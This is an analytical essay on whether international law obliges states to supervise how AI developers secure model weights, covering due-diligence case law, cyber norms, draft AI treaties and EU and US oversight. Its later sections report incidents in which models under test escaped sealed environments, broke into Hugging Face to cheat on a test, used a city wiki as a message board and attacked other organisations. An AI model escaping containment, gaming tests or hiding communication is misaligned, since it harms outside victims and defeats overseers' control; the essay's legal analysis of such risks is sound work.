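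Italy told the court about the laws it had passed and the other measures it had taken. The judges found that these did not amount to a systematic, coordinated and comprehensive response, and that the authorities had acted far too slowly for a danger of this size. The residents did not have to prove that the waste had made any particular person ill. Italy could not rely on scientific uncertainty about the precise health effects, because the risk was serious and well documented. The court gave Italy two years to draw up a full strategy, set up an independent body to monitor it and create a public information platform.

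Of these rulings, this one comes closest to finding a breach for poor supervision alone, since the judges did not find that officials had joined in the dumping or protected it. Foreign victims of a stolen AI model would still struggle to use the precedent, because a state's human rights obligations depend on its control over the people who hold the rights (Roma Tre University, 2025). The residents of Campania were in Italy, but patients in a hospital abroad would not normally be under the control of the state that failed to inspect the developer.

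### What a state knew and what it could do

Courts differ over how much a state has to know. The South China Sea arbitrators relied on evidence of actual knowledge, while the European court also counted what the Turkish authorities ought to have known. Roma Tre University also includes what a state ought to have known in its account of due diligence in general, and contrasts this with the rule on helping another state break the law, which requires actual knowledge.

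The choice matters in the hypothetical case of the forgotten server, which no official knew existed. If the home state is responsible only for what it actually knew, it can avoid responsibility by not knowing, and a ministry that never inspects is safer than one that does. If the state is responsible for what it should have known, the missing inspections count against it because they are why it didn't know. The second rule fits the purpose of vigilance much better. Even so, a complaining state would have a far stronger case if it could produce a written warning about the company that the ministry had received and ignored.

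Such warnings also serve as evidence. Whoever asserts a fact must prove it, a rule that helped Uruguay in 2010 and would normally protect a government accused of poor supervision. But a foreign government can prove that it sent a dated letter without access to the other state's files. The Philippines had letters about clams and almost none about dynamite, which was one of the arbitrators' stated reasons for treating the two differently.

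Courts expect more of a state when the potential harm is more severe. ITLOS considers the probability and magnitude of harm, and has also named urgency as a factor. It added that the standard can be even stricter when pollution crosses into another state's environment. A state that disregards a risk, or does not adequately account for it, falls short of due diligence even if the scientific evidence on the risk's probability and severity is insufficient.

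Capacity has two meanings in these cases. One is legal or practical power over the source of the danger. Roma Tre University sets this threshold fairly low, requiring an actual capacity to influence the source of risk but not full or effective control. The officers on the Chinese escort ships plainly had that capacity, as does a government that can license a company or order it to shut down a server.

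The other meaning is resources. ITLOS was more flexible about these in the climate opinion than its chamber had been in the Seabed opinion, and said that implementation may vary with a state's capabilities. States with greater means must do more, poorer states must do whatever they can, and no state may use limited means as an excuse to delay action unduly. This flexibility does little to help the few countries that host frontier developers, because most of them could easily afford inspectors.

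### Do courts simply defer to governments?

A sceptic would say that this body of law is less demanding than it looks. Four of the rulings, counting the Seabed opinion, are advisory opinions, in which judges could set high standards without applying them to a particular state. In *Pulp Mills* the judges had to apply the standard, and Uruguay won. China lost its case, but its own ships had guarded the poachers, so the case hardly tested supervision. The arbitrators also accepted that Chinese boats had used dynamite and cyanide, but made no finding against China on either. Courts leave the choice of measures to the state, and judges have neither the expertise nor much desire to tell a ministry how many inspectors to hire.

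None of the disputes between states described here ended with a finding of breach against a state that had seriously tried to supervise but done it badly. A government that inspects its AI developers once a year has little reason to fear a court ruling that it should have inspected them twice.

But the deference has limits. In its climate opinion, ITLOS held that courts should determine objectively what due diligence requires, rather than leave it largely to a state's own discretion. The judges also held that complying with the Paris Agreement is not enough to satisfy the separate duty to protect the oceans, so a state cannot assume that keeping one international commitment discharges another. They recognised that tracing damage in one country to another's emissions would be difficult, but they considered this a problem of proving causation and held that the duty still applied.

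The states that lost, China, Turkey and Italy, all had relevant laws and had been warned about a serious danger. But China could show no enforcement against the clam poachers, Turkey had let the tip operate in breach of its own standards, and Italy's measures were too slow and scattered for the scale of the problem. The judges compared what the authorities had known with what they had done about it, and a government with a statute but no inspectors would do badly in that comparison.

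The Italian case is the most worrying for such a government, because Italy had done much more than pass a statute. Its records showed activity, but not that the activity formed a plan or was reducing the danger. A supervisor that could produce only visit reports might have the same difficulty. Its case would be stronger if its records linked each warning to an inspection, the inspection to an order, and the order to a later check that the company had complied.

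## Does this duty cover the security of AI developers?

No treaty in force appears to oblige a state to make private companies secure their model weights. A government that complained about a theft would have to rely on customary law, which developed in response to other dangers. There is a reasonable argument that this law covers AI developers too, but a court could reject that argument without departing from precedent.

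Diplomats have not come close to filling the gap. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common international standards for the safety of advanced AI. The declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025 had 64 signatories, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. On cyber security, the final report of the OEWG, a UN working group that ran from 2021 to 2025, restated 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms". Digital Watch reported that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed with how little the draft reflected their discussions of due diligence. MacCarthy (2026), writing in August in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, expected the United States and China to begin talks on AI safety that September, but such talks would be a long way from a treaty with a security clause.

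### Finding a rule

The vigilance standard does not create a duty, so a claimant first needs a rule to attach the standard to. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), an article that draws on a meeting of experts at the think tank Chatham House, calls such a rule the "hook". Well-established hooks include the Genocide Convention, which obliges states to prevent genocide, and a 2001 UN Security Council resolution, which obliges them to prevent the financing and preparation of terrorism in their territory. Under that resolution, a home state would have to act if it knew that terrorists on its soil were preparing an attack with a stolen model. But the resolution does not require the state to guard the model beforehand.

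The broadest candidate is the no-harm rule from *Corfu Channel*, which forbids states from knowingly letting their territory be used to violate other states' rights. Lawyers disagree about how general the rule is, and the question is still unsettled at the highest level. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* points out that Albania had conceded the point in 1949, so the International Court of Justice stated the rule without hearing argument on it. In a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia, the Court expressly left open whether states have a general duty to prevent others from breaking international law. Supporters of a general rule cite the passage on prevention in *Pulp Mills*, but that case was about the environment. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings asked whether "the Court" had opened the door to a general customary duty not to harm other states' rights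 and interests.

Even a fully general no-harm rule would be awkward to apply to stolen weights. In the forgotten-server hypothetical, the thief wronged the company, and perhaps the home state if a foreign government sent him. The weights came from the home state's territory, but the criminals used them to attack the hospitals from somewhere else. The country with the hospitals would have to argue that leaving a dangerous file badly guarded amounts to letting one's territory be used against others, which stretches the rule's wording a good deal.

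### The 2001 articles and their physical limit

The duty to prevent transboundary harm avoids this difficulty because it applies to risky activities, whether or not anyone is doing wrong. Its fullest statement is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts use them as evidence of the law. Article 3 requires the state where the activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm", or at least to minimise the risk.

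Much of the text fits AI developers well. It covers lawful activities in a state's territory, and the states concerned need not share a border. The risk can be a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious, and it includes harm to people, property or the environment. A cyberattack that stopped hospitals treating patients would easily meet that threshold.

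The International Law Commission also expected governments to supervise. Its commentary explains "suitable monitoring mechanisms" as the inspections that states generally carry out on hazardous activities. A state must require prior authorisation for such activities, including those already under way when it accepts the articles, and must be ready to withdraw it. Where a private company runs the activity, the state must set up and apply a regulatory framework but need not involve itself in operations. The commentary includes a rare example of a state admitting that it had supervised private companies too little. After the Sandoz chemical accident polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

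The obstacle is Article 1, which limits the articles to harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences". The Commission added the limit to keep the subject manageable, mainly by excluding the effects of monetary and economic policy. But its commentary goes further than that purpose requires, because the activity itself must have a physical quality and the harm must result from that quality. The commentary gives the example of a stockpile of weapons. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile explodes, because the materials are explosive, but not the risk that someone uses the weapons in a war.

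A stolen model that criminals use to attack a hospital looks much more like the weapons being used than the stockpile exploding. A model that causes damage without an attacker is a closer parallel to an explosion. MacCarthy describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got out onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. But even that damage was to data, and a lawyer for the home state would deny that it was physical.

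A claimant could answer that the limit has outlived its purpose, because a cyberattack on a hospital is easy to distinguish from monetary policy, and a patient whose ventilator stops suffers a physical injury. Costa Rica's official position is that the duty to prevent transboundary harm also covers non-physical harm, including harm through computer networks. Norway applies the duty to hazardous activities "regardless of the nature of the activity". But *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* counts more than 25 states that accept a binding cyber duty, and only these two relied on transboundary harm. Two states are far too few to change a customary rule.

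Oyarzábal warned the Commission in July 2026 against using environmental law as a template for every other field, since parts of it may be too specific to the environment. He noted that several states had argued in the climate proceedings for a broader duty that would extend beyond environmental harm and have no threshold of significance. If the Commission adopted that view, the physical limit would matter much less. Oyarzábal did not endorse this view, and said that the Commission would have to explain how any broader duty related to the 2001 articles.

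### Cyber due diligence

States have argued for over a decade about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. This version of the duty also covers non-physical harm. The Czech Republic, for example, includes interference with critical infrastructure and malicious activity against its hospitals. That would solve the problem with the 2001 articles for the hospitals in the hypothetical case.

The difficulty is that governments disagree about whether the duty is law. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page in an online guide to cyber law, collects their official positions. France, Germany, Japan, Italy, the Netherlands and many others accept a binding duty, and the African Union did so in 2024 on behalf of its members. The United States has found too little state practice to support a general obligation, and the United Kingdom and Israel also deny that a binding cyber rule exists. Canada is still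 studying the question. A selection of the positions shows that those who accept the duty are also cautious about its reach:

| Government | Is it binding? | What must the state know? | Must it monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (2021) | No general obligation identified | It should act once another state notifies it | Not addressed |
| New Zealand (2020) | Not yet convinced | Actual knowledge, if a duty exists | Not all cyber activity |
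| Norway (2021) | Yes | What it knew or should have known | Not all cyber activity |
| Ireland (2023) | Yes | What it ought to have known may suffice | Not all activity, but it must act on identifiable risks |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Yes | What it knew or should have known | No general monitoring, but reasonable vigilance over networks |
| Austria (2024) | Yes | What it knew or should have known | Not at all times, but it needs a minimum capacity |

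The American position matters most in practice, because several of the leading developers are based in the United States. A claimant could more easily hold France to the duty, since France calls it a customary obligation and Mistral is based there.

### Known operations or continuing vigilance?

The most influential account of the cyber duty is in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which a group of international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia. According to Jensen (2018), who was one of the lawyers, the manual gives the group's opinion of the law as it stood in June 2016. It binds nobody, but every member had to agree to each rule, and more than fifty states took part in meetings to comment on the drafts.

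Rules 6 and 7 of the manual deal with due diligence. The experts agreed that the duty is binding and that it covers cyber operations from a state's territory that violate another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences there. They included operations that the state did not know about but should have, which is a stricter standard than New Zealand would apply. But *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* reports that they thought a state only has to take reasonable measures to end an operation, not to prevent one or to monitor cyber activity in its territory.

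The manual's reading conflicts with the vigilance standard of *Pulp Mills*, under which a state monitors operators before anything goes wrong. Under that standard, the home state of the forgotten server was already failing in its duty when years passed without an inspection, whereas under the manual's reading it had nothing to do until a harmful operation was under way. By then the weights had been stolen and the criminals were probably working from another country. If they had rented servers in the home state to run the model, the state would have to shut those servers down once it knew, but that duty only covers stopping an attack and doesn't require the state to keep the weights secure.

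Several good arguments support the manual's reading. Customary international law depends on what states do and accept as law, and even governments that consider the duty binding, such as Norway and the Czech Republic, reject a general duty to monitor. Monitoring would also be difficult because of the enormous volume of traffic through any country, and an authoritarian government could use such a duty as an excuse to spy on its citizens. If a state breaches a binding duty, the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offender comply. A vague duty of prevention would therefore give states more occasions to accuse each other and retaliate.

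Those who favour vigilance reply that a state can be held to what it "should have known" only if it has some duty to look. The International Law Commission described monitoring hazardous activities as "a natural attribute of any Government", and expected it even of poor states. In the cyber debate, the legal scholar Henning Lahmann has argued for a continuing "basic duty of vigilance". Ireland accepts that the duty includes prevention where a state is aware of an identifiable risk, although its example is a group in the state's jurisdiction that intends to attack another state.

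The objections to monitoring have little force against inspecting a handful of known companies. Israel opposes applying environmental due diligence to cyberspace because in environmental cases the state usually has control or at least oversight, as when it regulates a polluting power plant, while cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. A frontier developer is much more like the power plant than like cyberspace as a whole, so Israel's objection carries little weight here.

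Neither duty alone fully supports a claim about stolen weights, which needs both a duty to inspect and a notion of harm that includes non-physical harm. The duty to prevent transboundary harm requires inspections but covers only physical harm. The cyber duty covers non-physical harm, but most states that accept it do not extend it to general prevention. A court might combine the two, as Costa Rica does, and would have good policy reasons to do so. Based on governments' published positions, though, the manual describes cyber law as most states accept it more accurately than its critics do.

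### When the company is also a victim

At Fray Bentos, the regulated company itself discharged the waste. A developer whose model weights are stolen is instead the victim of a crime, and a government might well ask why it should be responsible to other states for a theft on its own territory.

The duty of prevention depends on the danger of an activity, not on anyone's guilt, so it can apply even when the developer is the victim of a theft. The state's role is to see that a developer holding something dangerous takes care of it. The comparison with a factory is imperfect, however, because a factory pollutes in the ordinary course of its work, while weights on a server harm nobody until they are stolen and misused.

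International law has sometimes held a state responsible for failing to stop what others did with a private company's product. The best-known example is the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned warships that British shipyards built and the Confederacy used against American shipping during the Civil War. The United States argued that Britain owed "active vigilance", while Britain argued that it owed only the care governments usually take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal seems to have preferred the American standard, and it criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend insufficient laws.

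The *Alabama* case is good authority that a third party's later act need not excuse the state, but it does not supply the missing rule for weights. The parallel with AI is that a private firm made something dangerous and others used it against a foreign country. But the shipbuilders handed over their ships willingly, and the law of neutrality already restricted what a neutral state could let its shipyards do for a country at war. The other cases in which states answered for outsiders' violence also rested on specific duties, such as the duty to protect foreign embassies.

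### Is foreseeability enough?

A home state could hardly claim it was unforeseeable that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal the strongest models. The law takes foreseeability into account. The International Law Commission wrote that a state does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but that it must know, or should have known, that an activity carries a risk of significant harm. The state must also try to find out which activities are risky. Oyarzábal added that greater technological capability raises the threshold of what a state should know.

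But foreseeability cannot create the duty by itself. Governments can foresee that people will misuse cars, chemicals and ordinary software, and nobody thinks international law makes them responsible for all of that misuse. Most states think the duty in cyberspace requires more specific knowledge than a general awareness of danger. The African Union, following *Corfu Channel*, says that a state's control over territory does not by itself prove that it knows what happens there. In Japan's clearest example of a duty to act, a government receives a credible warning from another state about a group the government supports.

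Foreseeability is more useful for setting how much care a state owes once a rule applies. *From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses it this way. It proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations partly by regulating the cloud companies that supply computing power for AI. The burden would depend on the severity and likelihood of harm, knowledge of the risk, control over the infrastructure and the means available. But the abstract applies this scheme to state obligations only "where applicable", so it leaves open whether a rule applies, which a claimant over stolen weights would have to show.

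An ignored warning about a developer's security would count even more against a government that had also tested the model and found that it could break into hospital networks. That government would know both what the model could do and how easily someone could steal it. Testing programmes therefore have a legal side effect, because officials who have examined a model can no longer say they did not know what a thief would gain.

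### What if the state allows others to publish their weights?

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download and modify these open-weight models. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. If a state lets one company publish its weights for anyone to download, it seems strange to say that the state breaches international law when a thief steals another company's weights.

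State practice supports the objection. Governments have mostly treated open release as a business decision or even encouraged it, and the Paris summit declaration endorsed open-source AI. According to MacCarthy, the voluntary US review of AI risks apparently leaves out open-weight models. A lawyer for the home state would cite all this as evidence that states do not consider themselves obliged to prevent the spread of weights.

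The usual reply is that the duty covers only models that are too dangerous to release. A state can allow shops to sell bleach and still require a laboratory to lock up its nerve agents. Özcan and colleagues propose a roughly similar division, in which developers release models openly only if there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. The duty would then cover the models that fail this test.

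This answers the objection in principle, but someone has to decide which weights are dangerous. Secrecy does not prove danger, because a company may keep its weights secret simply to make money from them. According to the same report, one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Unless a state makes its own judgement, both it and foreign governments would struggle to say which weights its duty covers.

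Open models can also make it harder to prove that the theft of a model caused damage. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lagged behind the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months. If criminals could have downloaded an equally capable model by the time of the attack, the home state could argue that the theft made no difference. Protecting a model may therefore matter most in its first year or so.

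A state should not gain much from pointing to an openly released model as dangerous as the stolen one if it knowingly allowed that release. If there is a duty to prevent the harm, permitting the release might be a second breach. MacCarthy wants governments to ban open models that fail safety reviews and thinks they could enforce the ban through cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face. Such a ban would not retrieve copies already downloaded, but it would make the state's position on guarded models much more consistent.

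### Security in the proposed AI treaties

A treaty could remove most of these doubts by stating the duty explicitly. The drafts published so far come from private organisations and do not bind any state. They focus on preventing the creation of certain AI systems rather than on theft.

The most ambitious proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. Under Article I, no party may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence or try to. The article also provides that each party "implements and carries out all other obligations, measures, and verification arrangements" in the agreement. A party that failed to do so at home would breach its obligations to all the others, which would not need to find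 a customary rule or prove physical consequences.

The draft also provides for "international supervision" of some AI infrastructure and capabilities well short of superintelligence, which only parties to it could have. A home state would therefore not be the sole judge of its own diligence. According to the commentary, a breakout of superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", which sounds much more like an obligation of result than the best efforts that due diligence requires. But Article I forbids building superintelligence and does not mention the theft of weights. A claimant relying on that article alone would have to show that the stolen model was helping someone build superintelligence, and proof that it was used to attack hospitals would not be enough.

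An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), comes closer to the hospital case in its preamble. It recognises that the danger can come from human misuse as well as from uncontrolled systems, and calls for monitoring of advanced hardware. A preamble helps to interpret a treaty but does not normally impose duties. To cover the forgotten server, a treaty would need an operative clause requiring each party to inspect how its developers store their weights, before anyone steals them.

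## How do governments supervise AI developers' security now?

Some governments have begun to supervise how AI developers guard their models, whether or not international law requires it. The European Union has a binding security rule, a supervisor and fines. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, has a few state laws and a voluntary federal framework that the White House has kept private. Neither appears to have sent inspectors to examine the machines that store a developer's model weights.

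### The European security rule

The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state and has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of such models to assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents, and ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate" or refer to a scale such as RAND's.

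The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) has more detail. Signing it helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but is not conclusive evidence. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This goal is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Signatories must protect a model against theft and unauthorised access throughout its life, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. They must also report a theft of weights to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these companies, within five days of learning of it.

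The code's duty to protect a model until deletion does not apply to any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. This exemption is sensible because a thief gains little from a model worse than a free one. But it may exclude the copy on the forgotten server in the hypothetical case, since the copies that a company forgets are likely to be old, and open models may already have overtaken them. By Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, a forgotten copy could lose the code's protection within a year or two.

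*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. Meta must still comply with Article 55 for any model the article covers, but it has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

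### Four powers and a small staff

These duties had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the four main ones:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order a provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
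- Article 101 lets it impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request. Before issuing an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

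This is much of what the Seabed Disputes Chamber expected of a sponsoring state in 2011, including obligations that an authority can enforce. But none of the four powers allows officials to enter a building and examine servers. An evaluation under Article 92 reveals little about how hard a model is to steal, though it can show what a thief would gain from it. To find out how a company stores its weights, the AI Office mainly has to ask the company. The fine for incomplete answers gives the company a reason to be thorough, but it will still leave out a server it has forgotten.

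The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report violations. An engineer might know about a server that management has lost track of, so a tip could be more useful than a formal request to the company.

The Office is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 145 staff in all, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.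 Three dozen people could closely monitor the security of five or six companies if they did nothing else, but the Office also enforces rules on copyright, transparency and prohibited uses of AI. Securing data centres also requires different specialists from testing models.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Some accounts give 1 September, but TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) says the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing that day. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, which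 also fits the earlier date.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked about physical infrastructure, outside evaluators' access to models, and how developers monitor use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

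The Commission did not name the developers it had asked about security. Virkkunen said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission was already in close dialogue with some. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said they went mainly to companies without informal contacts with the Office, as Cornelißen reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had such contacts, so two of the most advanced developers may have faced no formal security questions in August. Informal talks can be franker than a legal questionnaire, but they come with no deadline and no penalty for a misleading answer. They also leave a weaker record for a government that later has to prove it was vigilant.

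By October the Office wanted more than informal talks, and it sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It did so because the companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems in a series of incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment in response, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

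In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It was also preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had asked questions about weight security but had announced no order or fine over it, which is a reasonable pace for a new regulator. But an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, points out that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

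### Who told the supervisor about Hugging Face?

The best-known of these incidents tested whether a supervisor learns of trouble without being told. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, including its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, in a sealed environment. Stan recounts that the models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to cheat on the test. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

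Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. In early August, Meta became the third large developer to report such a breach, according to Nolan (2026).

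Accounts differ on how the EU learned of OpenAI's role, though in both the information came from OpenAI itself. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission before their incidents became public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). The official was better placed to know what the Commission had received, but also had a reason to defend the Commission.

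Later incidents followed a similar course. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission said that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when OpenAI had filed it. Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites press reports that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. On 11 September outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software library service, in May.

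Most regulators depend heavily on reports from the companies they supervise, and a new regulator would almost have to do the same. But thefts of model weights are hard to detect this way. Hugging Face was an outside victim with its own security team and every reason to complain. When someone copies a model's weights, the victim is the developer, and if it doesn't notice the theft, there may be nobody to report it until the thief uses the model. A supervisor that waits for reports would then learn of the theft at about the same time as the hospitals.

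### Are unreleased models covered?

The incident also exposed a gap in the Act's coverage. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the incident therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. But the Digital SME Alliance, a trade association, pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. The second model was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and OpenAI's technical report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to it, according to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

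Andrš argues that the Act may cover a model that a company uses internally and never sells. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research, which would also bring them under the Act.

For weight security, this dispute matters more than the size of the fine. A developer's newest model is usually its most capable, and a thief would gain most by taking it before customers can use it. If Küsters is right, the EU's legal duty may begin only when the model goes on sale. The code of practice covers a model's entire life, so its signatories have promised to protect unreleased models too. But the Commission would find it harder to fine a company for breaking a promise that goes further than the law.

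### A supervisor far from the servers

*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan 2026) explains that the AI Office's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Most of the companies the Office supervises are not European. The main exception is Mistral, and France would presumably cite the Commission's work as part of its own supervision of the company.

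The EU's strongest power over American developers is its control of its own market. A recall would stop Europeans from using a model, but the weights would stay on a server in the United States, as easy to steal as before. To make that server safer, the Commission has to rely on orders to reduce risk, backed by fines and the threat of lost sales. Using these powers also brings political backlash. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

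European supervision would not fulfil the United States' own duty, if it has one, because a home state is responsible for what its own authorities do. It could even weaken the US position. If the Commission wrote to the US government that it had found a California developer protecting its model weights poorly, that letter would be a dated warning of the kind that counted against China over the harvesting of giant clams.

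### Washington's private framework

The federal government's main instrument is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers may give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

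The White House completed the framework on time and showed a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House does not plan to release the text and that only participating companies can see the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

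The order deals with security mainly where the government handles a model. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the government's early access to models comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and the agencies were to decide on safeguards for model weights later. These conditions are useful because a government that collects details of the best models becomes a target too, a risk that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* raises. But they protect only what a company lends to the government, not the company's own servers.

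Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people who attended White House meetings, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but not open models. The covered models are largely the ones whose weights are worth stealing. But the published accounts of the framework describe tests of what the models can do and mention no checks on how developers store them. The framework could contain more than these accounts describe, since few outsiders have seen it.

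### Is the framework a licence in disguise?

The order does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for AI models. Conner nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and according to the briefing on Mondaq, participation is close to mandatory in practice because a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and a damaged reputation. DW reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which is some evidence for this view because the company acted much as if it needed a permit.

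If this is a licence, it covers only a model's release. The government reviews a model shortly before release, when the weights may already have been on the developer's servers for months, and it might never review a model that the company doesn't intend to release, such as the internal research model in the Hugging Face incident. The government also hasn't published any condition on storing weights that it could enforce by withholding approval. Without a security condition, a permit would do little to show that the state supervises security.

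The US government may also have restricted models more directly. Cornelißen cites American blocks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to show how quickly Europe can lose access to a model. The article does not give the blocks' legal basis, so it does not confirm other accounts that describe them as export controls. If they were export controls, they would show that the United States has real power over its developers and can use it quickly, which would make it hard for the government to claim that it lacks capacity. But export controls govern who may lawfully receive a model abroad and do not secure the model against theft.

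### Three state laws

American states have gone further than the federal government on securing model weights. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law explicitly covers unreleased models, whose status is disputed in Europe.

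New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are built in much the same way. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three in mid-2026, when the Illinois bill was still awaiting the governor's signature:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Part of a published framework | Part of a published framework | Part of a published framework |
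| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |

In all three states the developer writes its own security standard. Under California's law, a company that keeps a modest promise is less likely to be fined than one that falls short of an ambitious one. Publishing the frameworks limits this problem somewhat, since customers, journalists and rival companies can compare them. But a framework only describes a company's security, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the company has overlooked a server. Illinois comes closest to an outside check with its audits, although it has no system for licensing the auditors.

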